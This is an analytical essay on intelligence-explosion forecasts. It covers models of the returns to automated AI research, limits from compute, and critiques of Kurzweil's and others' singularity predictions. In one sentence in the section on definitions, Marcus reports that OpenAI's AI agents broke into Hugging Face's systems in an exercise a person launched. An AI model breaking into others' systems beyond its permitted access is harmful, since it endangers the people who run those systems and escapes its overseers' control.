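The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research at a given moment, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. If research is fully automated, E is proportional to A, so dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β) for some constant c. The percentage growth rate is then c·A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1.

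To find how quickly progress would accelerate, let S be the quality of software, starting at 1, let g0 be its initial growth rate, and write φ for λ − β. (This φ is one less than the exponent in Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge.) The growth rate is then g0·S^φ, so

dS/dt = g0·S^(1+φ), which gives S^(−φ) = 1 − φ·g0·t.

The growth rate at time t is therefore g0/(1 − φ·g0·t). It reaches ten times its initial value when the denominator falls to 0.1, after 0.9/(φ·g0) years.

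Suppose that software would triple in a year at its initial rate, so g0 is ln 3, or about 1.1, and that φ is 1/3. The pace of progress then increases tenfold in about 2.5 years. For S^φ to reach 10, S must reach 1,000, so this requires a thousandfold improvement in the software, with the same law holding throughout. About three months later the formula gives an infinite value, so the law must have failed by then.

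Chan and colleagues arrive at about 1.5 years. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39 and φ 0.39, and assume that software quality now doubles every 4.5 months.

| | Example above | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth of software | 3-fold a year | about 6-fold a year |
| φ | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Time until progress is ten times faster | 2.5 years | about 1.5 years |
| Improvement in software by then | 1,000-fold | about 370-fold |
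| Time for the same improvement at the initial pace | 6.3 years | 3.2 years |

(The formula gives 1.25 years for their inputs. They get 17 months because they let the first doubling take a full 4.5 months, although growth would already be speeding up during it.)

The last row shows that the explosion would save little time at first. In Chan and colleagues' case, steady progress would reach the same level less than two years later. The difference would become large after that, if the law still holds.

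This calculation is more optimistic than it looks. It counts time only from the point when AI does all the research, which it does not yet do, and the tenfold increase applies only to software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from using more compute. If so, making software progress ten times as fast would make AI as a whole improve only five or six times as fast as it does today.

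λ = 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and Chan and colleagues list this duplication among the frictions. With λ = 1 and the same r, the formula gives about 1.7 years instead of 1.25, but the required improvement in software rises from about 370-fold to almost 4,000-fold. The lower λ therefore changes the timing fairly little, but the law would have to hold over a much wider range.

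The values of λ and β are averages of estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers in three fields: computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured results by estimates of how fast each field's algorithms had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the interval for language models excludes a loop that slows down.

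Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in these figures. Counting papers on language models misses ideas that came from other research. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a type of connection inspired by work on computer vision. They also had only an average rate of improvement for the software, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

As a check, they looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year, its spending on compute at about 1.3, and the efficiency of language models at about 1.1. If compute is given a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of the cost, total research input grew at about 1.15 a year and r is about 0.96. Two reasonable methods therefore give answers on opposite sides of the threshold.

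Chan and colleagues identify further errors that could make estimates of r too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so some gains credited to software may have needed more compute, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

### Harder ideas and the measurement of intelligence

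Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make over time, as fish in a deep pond get harder to catch once the easiest are gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. In his example closest to AI, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more money and labour into it. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

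These figures show that ideas become harder to find, but not that r is below 1, and the semiconductor figures suggest that it is above 1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is about 21 doublings, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, which is only about four. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of roughly 5. That is too high for a software loop, because the effort that Bloom and colleagues measured includes spending on equipment, while the software argument assumes that only research labour grows. But research productivity can clearly fall a long way while r stays above 1.

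Thorstad's better point is that high returns may not last, because a slight fall in returns, repeated over many rounds of improvement, adds up to a large one. Chan and colleagues agree that physical limits on computation must eventually push r below 1, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. In Walsh's extreme case, each generation of machines gains half as much intelligence as the one before, so the machines can improve forever without exceeding twice their original intelligence.

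How much this matters depends on the forecast. Thorstad argues against a singularity in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He says such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Estimates of r with intervals as wide as Ho and Whitfill's don't provide it. Chan and colleagues make the weaker claim that years of AI progress could happen in months, which would require r to stay above 1 for only a few years. Thorstad's arguments are good reason to expect such a burst to end, but much weaker grounds for ruling one out.

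Thorstad also doubts that intelligence has grown as fast as computer hardware. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that the intelligence of computers grew by the same factor.

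Walsh shows that whether intelligence is growing exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, because exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. In chess ratings, for example, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 points to about a hundred to one, so a rating that rises linearly means exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent. The linear gains in chess ratings are therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, just as an exponential curve on some other scale would be weak evidence for one.

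The models built around r avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, which has natural units, but this means they describe something partly different from growing intelligence. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that they describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their quality stays the same. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Real AI systems would also become more capable, which could make research progress faster than the models predict, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more intelligent one is worth.

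### Limits on the loop

Even if r is high enough, the loop might run short of something other than researchers. Compute is the most serious candidate, because AI researchers test new ideas by running experiments that need compute. If a fixed supply of compute makes up two thirds of research input, extra labour has only a third of its usual effect. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would divide r by three and put all their estimates below 1. The highest central estimate would fall from about 1.9 to 0.63.

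In that calculation, labour can replace compute up to a point. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which replacing it is harder. If C is compute and L is labour, both set to 1 today and given equal weight, the pace of progress is (½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where a more negative ρ means that labour is a poorer substitute for compute. With ρ = −0.2 and unlimited labour, the second term vanishes and the pace levels off at 2^5, or 32 times today's, which agrees with Davidson's figure of about 30. That ceiling leaves room for the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues discuss. However, there is no good estimate of ρ, and with ρ = −1 unlimited labour would only double the pace.

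The outcome also depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. Chan and colleagues report, based on limited data, that a software explosion is impossible if experiments do have to grow. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem on their own, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and for the full-sized system by the same factor. Researchers can already predict some features of large systems from very small ones, and if automated researchers became much better at this, compute would matter less.

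Data is less of an obstacle in AI research than elsewhere. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. But in mathematics and programming, AI systems already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. The same is true of much of AI research but often not of biology, so an intelligence explosion might produce very good AI researchers well before equally good biologists.

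Tasks that only people can do might also slow progress. Thorstad points out that if a machine does nine tenths of a job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job is only ten times faster. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this problem with two measures of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it does with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, companies spread the same compute over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both measures.

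Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. He puts the returns on capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, and the returns on efficiency at 1.07, just above it. Both estimates are uncertain. When he drew 200,000 sets of inputs from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them, though he says this share is not the probability of an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

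In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates research completely, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to humans shrinks quickly enough. Thorstad's claim that a single bottleneck is enough to stop an explosion therefore holds only if the bottleneck does not keep shrinking. However, Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion in the 49 per cent of cases where his model produces one.

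The last limit is time. The longest training runs take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the ninth takes about two weeks. Progress at that speed would require much shorter training runs, or improvements that do not need a new run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so both could get progressively faster. That could work if companies use the efficiency gains to finish sooner rather than to build larger systems.

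Ord shows that if every trip around the loop takes at least some fixed time, software cannot become infinitely good at a finite date, however much it improves on each trip. Growth could still be faster than exponential. For example, dA/dt = A·log A gives double exponential growth, which remains finite at every date and which Kurzweil once fitted to the history of computing.

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the loop like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that compares the extra research productivity an improvement creates with the increase in difficulty that follows. When this number is above 1, small gains grow with each development cycle, by at most that factor. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a three-month cycle, an extra gain would roughly double in a year. In Burtsev's model, research also becomes harder as an approach nears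 its limits, which eventually brings the number below 1, so a strong explosion can be temporary. A group of companies that copy one another's advances can push the number above 1 even if no company could do so alone.

Greater intelligence saves the least time where experiments are physical. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) simulated researchers who differed in how well they chose which ideas to test. When each test took 100 times as long, even a researcher who chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish, up from 9.4. The simulation is simple, and Luuk fixed the length of a test in advance, but it illustrates why an intelligence explosion in software would not immediately bring the nanorobots and longer lives that Kurzweil expects.

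### Relation to Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil's argument contains the same feedback. The model in his 2001 essay is equivalent to setting both λ and β to 1 in Jones's equation. This makes r exactly 1, so he needed rising spending to make the growth rate itself increase. In the software argument, an r above 1 makes the growth rate increase without more spending.

A still earlier version combines the two arguments. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, started from the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years. Suppose that each doubling takes researchers two years of work, and that AI systems take over this work once they match people. After two years the systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with the whole infinite series taking four years. Hutter considers this the most compelling argument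 for a singularity. It depends on Kurzweil's price trend only until AI matches people, but it assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last.

The software argument does not depend on computing continuing to get cheaper, since Chan and colleagues hold compute roughly constant. It also does not depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power or a belief that people will merge with machines. Either the software argument or the hardware argument can fail while the other holds. AI could still improve exponentially as people spend more on chips and research even if r is below 1, and software might still accelerate even if chips stop getting cheaper.

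The software argument and Kurzweil's are not fully independent, however. Both require AI that can do research as well as people can, and cheap computing contributed much to AI's progress so far. The estimates of r also come from a period when companies were rapidly increasing their use of compute. They might not hold if that growth stopped, which is when the software argument would have to work without Kurzweil's trend.

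An explosion could also mean reaching the threshold Kurzweil originally set for 2045 sooner than steady growth in price-performance would, which is only in the 2070s. If a 370-fold gain in software efficiency counts as extra computing power, it equals eight and a half doublings of hardware, which would take about eleven years at sixteen months each.

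## The charge that singularity predictions repeat themselves

Many critics respond to both arguments by saying they have heard them before. This charge combines five complaints: that the singularity is always about twenty years away, that its advocates reissue the same charts and arguments, that decades have passed without the self-improving machine Good described, that speakers change the definition to suit themselves, and that the pattern resembles religious prophecy. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and a forecaster may deserve one but not the others.

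### The expired predictions

Critics keep citing the same few statements, and not always accurately. Muehlhauser (2016) read many of them in context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Critics usually cite Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Muehlhauser dates the sentence to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face, so he was predicting what machines would be technically able to do, not that they would replace everyone. By 1980 machines were nowhere near able to do all the work people do.

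In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Critics quote this statement most often, but his other dates are more damaging because they changed. In 1959 he guessed twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put the machine between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24 since 1962.

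The most quotable prediction is also the least reliably sourced. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) wrote in *Life* magazine that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so and later called the quotation made up. There are good reasons to doubt Darrach, whose article calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and who, according to a complaint by one of the scientists behind the robot in the article, described demonstrations he never saw. The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI nevertheless lists the quotation as a failed prediction. Critics would do better to cite Minsky's 1967 statement that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

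The same website lists 2010 as the date predicted in 1988 by Moravec, whose study of the retina Kurzweil used. Because the list is anonymous, this entry deserves less weight than the others until someone checks it against what Moravec wrote.

Vinge's best-known sentence, which History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* reproduces, is "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." By that sentence alone, the deadline passed in 2023. But Vinge also gave a range of 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended. In *Technological Singularity*, a copy of the 1993 paper, he explains that he added the range because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The charge of repetition is therefore at least 33 years old, and Vinge answered it well by naming years that could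 prove him wrong.

| Forecaster and year | Event | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | machines able to do any human work | 1980 | 20 |
| Good, 1962 | intelligence explosion | 1978 | 16 |
| Good, 1965 | ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | by 2000 | 35 |
| Good, 1970 | ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take 10 | 24 |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | 3 to 8 |
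| Moravec, 1988 (second-hand) | human-level AI | 2010 | 22 |
| Vinge, 1993 | superhuman intelligence | 2023, range 2005 to 2030 | 30, range 12 to 37 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | human-level AI | 2029 | 30 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | singularity | 2045 | 40 |

The list is also selective, because people remember bold predictions. In the years when AI researchers were supposedly promising thinking machines within two decades, most made no such promise. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. By Muehlhauser's reading of the histories, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The wave of enthusiasm in the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

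### Always twenty years away

The economist John Quiggin makes this charge most directly in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), where he compares superhuman AI with fusion power, which also stays twenty years away. While reading a debate about AI and economic growth in October 2026, he realised that his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book already contained the relevant analysis, and he reprinted the review.

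The complaint is partly true of the field. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the most common dates were 15 to 25 years ahead. The complaint also fits Good in the 1960s, but not Kurzweil. Someone who always said "twenty years" would have named 2025 in 2005 and would name 2046 now, whereas Kurzweil named 2045 both times. That date was forty years away when Quiggin first reviewed Kurzweil's book and is nineteen years away now, so the joke about fusion fits it in 2026 only because Kurzweil has kept the same date.

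Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports the date in the 2024 book more loosely, as some time in the 2040s. That would allow a delay of a few years, but Kurzweil has not announced one. The absence of human-level AI or a singularity in 2026 is therefore not evidence against either of his main dates.

The dates for some of Kurzweil's lesser predictions have passed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty, but it could not. In the 2024 book he expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2030, when medicine will add more than a year to life expectancy for each year that passes. The critics have a case on this point, because he has replaced a failed medical prediction for 2024 with another for 2030.

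Sceptics also use the figure of twenty years, and they can also be wrong. In the autumn of 2014 the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio predicted that computers able to interpret images on their own were at least twenty years away. According to Sam Kean's *We Are the Borg* in The American Scholar, Google released a program that did so a month later.

Quiggin's review contains a much better argument than the comparison with fusion. He dismissed Kurzweil's claims about biotechnology and nanotechnology and thought only the appeal to Moore's law worth taking seriously. He argued that whether cheaper computing transforms the economy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If it is below one, people spend less on computing as its price falls towards zero, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. If it is above one, computing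 takes a growing share of spending, and each industry that becomes digital begins to grow at the pace of computer hardware. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990. Only a value very close to one would keep the whole economy growing at its usual 3 per cent or so.

He judged in 2005 that the value was slightly above one. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out that the spread of information technology would bring unprecedented growth, and he thought even a small probability of this was worth planning for. He thus conceded a good deal to Kurzweil, even though he compares superhuman AI with fusion power.

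One of his readers, J. W. Mason, thought this too generous. In the comments on *Singularity review repost* (2012), which Quiggin published under the name John Q, Mason pointed out that the current dollar value of all the computers in the United States had risen by only 3 per cent between 2001 and 2011. The official index of their quantity had risen by 133 per cent, because statisticians count a faster machine as more than one machine. Mason showed that this method pushes the measured elasticity towards one regardless of how buyers behave. Both men were discussing something that economists could measure and that might change, and neither needed the claim that people had predicted a singularity before.

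### The same charts and arguments

The *Nautilus* reviewer found that Kurzweil's tone and expectations had hardly changed in twenty years. *Publishers Weekly*, reviewing his 2024 book, complained that he supports most of his arguments with "only his unwavering confidence" in scientific progress. The science journalist John Horgan was harsher, wondering in *Scientific American*'s "Singularity Schtick", written around 2010, whether Kurzweil still believed his own predictions or repeated them to sell books, lectures and health supplements.

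A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Repetition is similarly neutral. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Kurzweil would probably have written a second book about the singularity whether or not his argument was sound, so the book's existence supports neither side. Ten people who make the prediction from the same chart provide only one piece of evidence. Likewise, an argument that was good in 2005 is no worse for appearing again. Nobody should fault Quiggin for reusing his review, which he first posted as *Singularity draft review* (2005), reposted in 2012 with the remark that he saw no need to change much, and reprinted in 2026.

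Kurzweil added nineteen years of computing prices to his case and replaced his account of where the software would come from. The *Publishers Weekly* verdict is unfair to those parts of his case. It is about right for the nanorobots, for which he still has no comparable record of progress towards a working device.

### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart has a deeper fault in that it would have looked equally persuasive in any century. It plots major events in the history of life and technology, with how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that descends towards the present. Kurzweil takes this as evidence that change has been speeding up since long before there were people.

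Kevin Kelly criticized Kurzweil's chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium that he wrote in 2006 and reposted in 2026. He noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before he wrote the essay. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line, the singularity fell in 2006. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity that year.

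This is because a line that slopes at 45 degrees on such a chart means that the gap between events is always the same fraction of their age. If the fraction is a half, events happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many packed in just before age zero. Age zero is the day someone draws the chart, so the year 2045 has no special place on it.

Gaps can shrink in this way without any real acceleration. Suppose that important events have always happened at a steady rate of one a year, but that people remember only a tenth of those from ten years ago, a hundredth of those from a hundred years ago and a thousandth of those from a thousand years ago. The gap between remembered events will then roughly equal their age, which on Kurzweil's axes is a straight line descending to the present. Recent events do leave fuller records than ancient ones, so this effect must account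 for some of the slope in his graph.

Kelly overstates his case when he writes that any graph with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity now. A complete record of events at a steady rate would give a horizontal line. The slope must therefore come from real acceleration, fading records or both, and old lists of milestones could help to distinguish these causes. If events had been accelerating towards 2045, with each gap half the time remaining, a scholar in 1800 would have found no gap shorter than about 120 years. If the scholar's milestones crowded towards 1800 instead, the cause would be fading records. Kelly clearly expects the second result, but he relies on an imaginary Franklin and does not examine a real list from that time.

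Until someone does, the chart is not evidence for a date. Kelly's objection does not affect the calculations behind 2029 and 2045, which use the price-performance of computing. A calculation per second meant the same thing in 1950 as it does now, and Kurzweil compares the price with the computing power of a brain, which stays the same no matter when he draws the graph.

It also does not show that a sudden change can never come. Kelly says in his 2026 introduction that the singularity "never comes". In the comments on Kelly's repost, a reader objected that the rules of a system can change abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. In a reply, someone who appears to be Kelly accepts this, admits to having confused such a transition with an intelligence explosion, and allows that a transition could happen "any day now".

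### The resemblance to prophecy

Kelly also compares the singularity with the Rapture, when some Christians believe Jesus will return and lift the faithful to heaven without dying. Kurzweil's readers, too, may hope to become immortal if they live until the 2040s. Horgan calls the movement a cult and uses the phrase "rapture of the geeks". When *The New York Times* listed successful people who took the singularity seriously, Horgan answered that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics, and that their faith did not make resurrection any more credible.

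Palladium's 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* places fear of AI in a long series of public fears of technological catastrophe, which began with industrial war after 1918 and went on to include nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming. It separates these from older millenarian movements, whose members expected a permanent utopia. Kurzweil's forecast resembles the older kind more closely, though he expects technology to bring the utopia about.

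The resemblance offers a second explanation of why people believe in the singularity. If many of them would find the idea attractive whether or not it was true, its popularity is poor evidence for it. The same caution applies to Kurzweil's own confidence. Horgan quotes the *Times* as reporting that he intends to live for hundreds of years and to resurrect his father, and a man with such hopes may be too easily satisfied with the evidence for them. (Statisticians have looked for this bias under the name of the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that forecasters place the event just within their own lifetimes.)

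But a psychological explanation of a belief cannot refute it. The Palladium essay grants that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, and one of its examples shows why. Between the world wars, some people predicted that bombers would destroy civilization by attacking cities. They were right about the bombing, though they greatly overestimated its strategic effect. A critic who had dismissed them as prophets of doom would have missed the part they got right. This is the weakest of the five complaints, because the comparison with religion gives no reason to think that computing will stop getting cheaper or that the returns to research effort are below one.

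### A definition that moves

In 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the singularity had come, a few weeks after Elon Musk had said the same in a post on X. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had placed humanity at the "foothills of the singularity" in May. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up".

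Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, replied in July 2026 with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term, so he tried several definitions. He argued that an age of abundance has not come, and that growth is not beyond human control because people can still switch the systems off. He pointed out that a person at OpenAI had launched the exercise in which the company's AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. People have also not merged with machines, as Kurzweil's sense requires. Finally, he thought people could still see into the future, which rules out the horizon sense.

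Marcus's strongest test uses Good's definition, a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Eighteen months earlier, for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus had listed ten things that an AI as good as the best people should be able to do. By his own count, present systems could do at most two. Someone else might count differently, but a machine that met Good's definition should do all ten easily.

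Some of his other tests are weaker. He notes that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have been hiring again. This shows that AI has not yet replaced those workers at an acceptable cost, but the usual definitions of the singularity are not about employment. The off switch is also a weak test. Good hoped that his machine would be docile, so under Good's definition an intelligence explosion could happen under full human control.

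The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different difficulty in an interview with *Business Insider*, according to The Week. People might enter the singularity without noticing, as an astronaut falling into a large black hole would not notice crossing its event horizon. Kelly makes a similar point with an imagined caveman who tries to convince his companions that they have begun to use language. This difficulty is a further reason to avoid the horizon sense of "singularity" in forecasts, but it does not excuse the executives, who could have said which abilities or rates of progress they had in mind.

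The complaint about definitions holds up best. Without a fixed definition, advocates can announce success at any time and critics can always ask for more. The complaint also applies to Kurzweil, though less than to Altman or Musk. He has kept the same date for the singularity but now expects a smaller expansion of intelligence by then.

### Sixty years without the loop

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) uses the historical record to argue against two 2025 publications that predict catastrophe from superintelligent AI. Both rely on Good's intelligence explosion. Mohamed El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, finds "exactly zero instances" of it in the sixty years since Good described it. In his account, experiments designed to produce self-improvement brought modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. He adds that people, not AI systems, devised every major advance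 in model design between 2023 and 2025, and that performance has followed smooth curves as companies have added computing power, with no sudden upward bend.

He also compares spending with results. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. This drop is weak evidence of diminishing returns, however, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent.

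El Louadi concludes that the long absence of self-improving AI "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism", meaning that people should lower their probability in proportion to the evidence. He is right that some update is due, but its size depends on how likely self-improving AI was to arrive in each of the years that passed.

Suppose that since 1965 there had been a constant 2 per cent chance each year of an intelligence explosion. The probability of going 61 years without one would be 0.98^61, or about 0.29, so its absence would not be extraordinary. The table gives this probability for other yearly chances. The last column is for someone who in 1965 gave even odds to the stated yearly chance and to the view that an explosion is impossible. It shows the probability they would still give to the stated yearly chance after 61 years without an explosion.

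| Yearly chance since 1965 | Probability of 61 empty years | Belief in 2026, from 50% in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54% | 35% |
| 2% | 29% | 23% |
| 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The years that have passed without the event are strong evidence against a yearly chance of 5 per cent, which implies an average wait of twenty years, as Simon and Good in his early work hoped. They are only moderate evidence against a yearly chance of 2 per cent, which, if correct, would still give a probability of about 32 per cent that the event happens between now and 2045.

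Assuming a constant chance also misrepresents the argument. The loop cannot begin until AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, and no system before the 2020s came close. For most of the sixty years, believers and sceptics both expected no explosion, so its absence then does not favour either side. Most AI researchers also turned to narrower problems after the early 1970s, which contradicts El Louadi's description of sixty years of "concerted effort" towards an explosion.

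Believers who use this defence, that the necessary conditions have only just been met, must accept that the absence of a singularity will be stronger evidence against them from now on. If they keep moving the starting date, no failure can ever count against the forecast. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in the AI of 2026, and if measurements of the past two years support him, El Louadi's record ends just before it becomes informative. El Louadi's complaint therefore refutes the early dates and gives a modest reason for doubt, but it cannot show that the loop will fail once AI does the research.

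### What a failed date does to a method

A failed prediction also lowers trust in the method that produced it. Suppose someone thinks a method is equally likely to be good, giving correct dates 80 per cent of the time, or bad, giving them 20 per cent of the time. After one miss, the probability that it is good falls from 50 to 20 per cent. After a second, independent miss, it falls to about 6 per cent.

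Simon, Good and Minsky relied on their expert judgment. Good called his dates guesses, and none of the three derived his predictions from a measured trend. Their failures are a strong reason to discount such judgments, including those of executives who now announce a singularity without defining it, but a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast calculated from data.

Vinge and Kurzweil instead extrapolated the trend in computer hardware. If Moravec did set the date of 2010, his failed prediction counts most against Kurzweil's, because Kurzweil relied on Moravec's work. Vinge's range runs to the end of 2030, a year after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. By then, extrapolating from hardware will have produced either a successful forecast or a series of misses, though the misses would not be fully independent, since all of these forecasters relied on much the same trend.

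Chan and colleagues' software argument has no such record, good or bad, because their calculation does not give the year in which AI takes over the research. Earlier failures are therefore little evidence against their equation, but anyone who uses expert judgment to add a starting date is relying on a method with a poor record.

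## The charge that the technical problems are underestimated

Some critics argue that the technical work is harder than forecasters think. In the best-known exchange on this point, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, and Kurzweil replied there a week later. Both sides assumed that human-level AI would require a much better understanding of the brain, but AI has since advanced a long way without one.

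### Software and the complexity brake

Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would take "a very long time". They argued that faster hardware only runs today's programs faster, and that human-level AI needs new programs. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, AI Impacts' reconstruction of their argument, lists three ways to get such programs: scientists could understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

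They doubted that brain science would speed up enough, because its discoveries come irregularly. Their examples include neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself, and long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons. They also thought that intelligence gets harder to understand as research advances, an effect they called the complexity brake. In extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they write that deeper study of a natural system requires "more and more specialized knowledge" and ever more complicated theories. According to Daniel Honan, Allen told *Forbes* that engineering a brain was like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

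Copying a brain would not avoid the problem. A scan shows where the neurons are, but a working copy also needs to reproduce how each part behaves. In the same way, Allen and Greaves argued, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* takes up. They also saw no exponential improvement in AI research, which tries to build intelligence from scratch. They described systems such as IBM's Watson as brittle and unable to generalise, although Watson had just beaten the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

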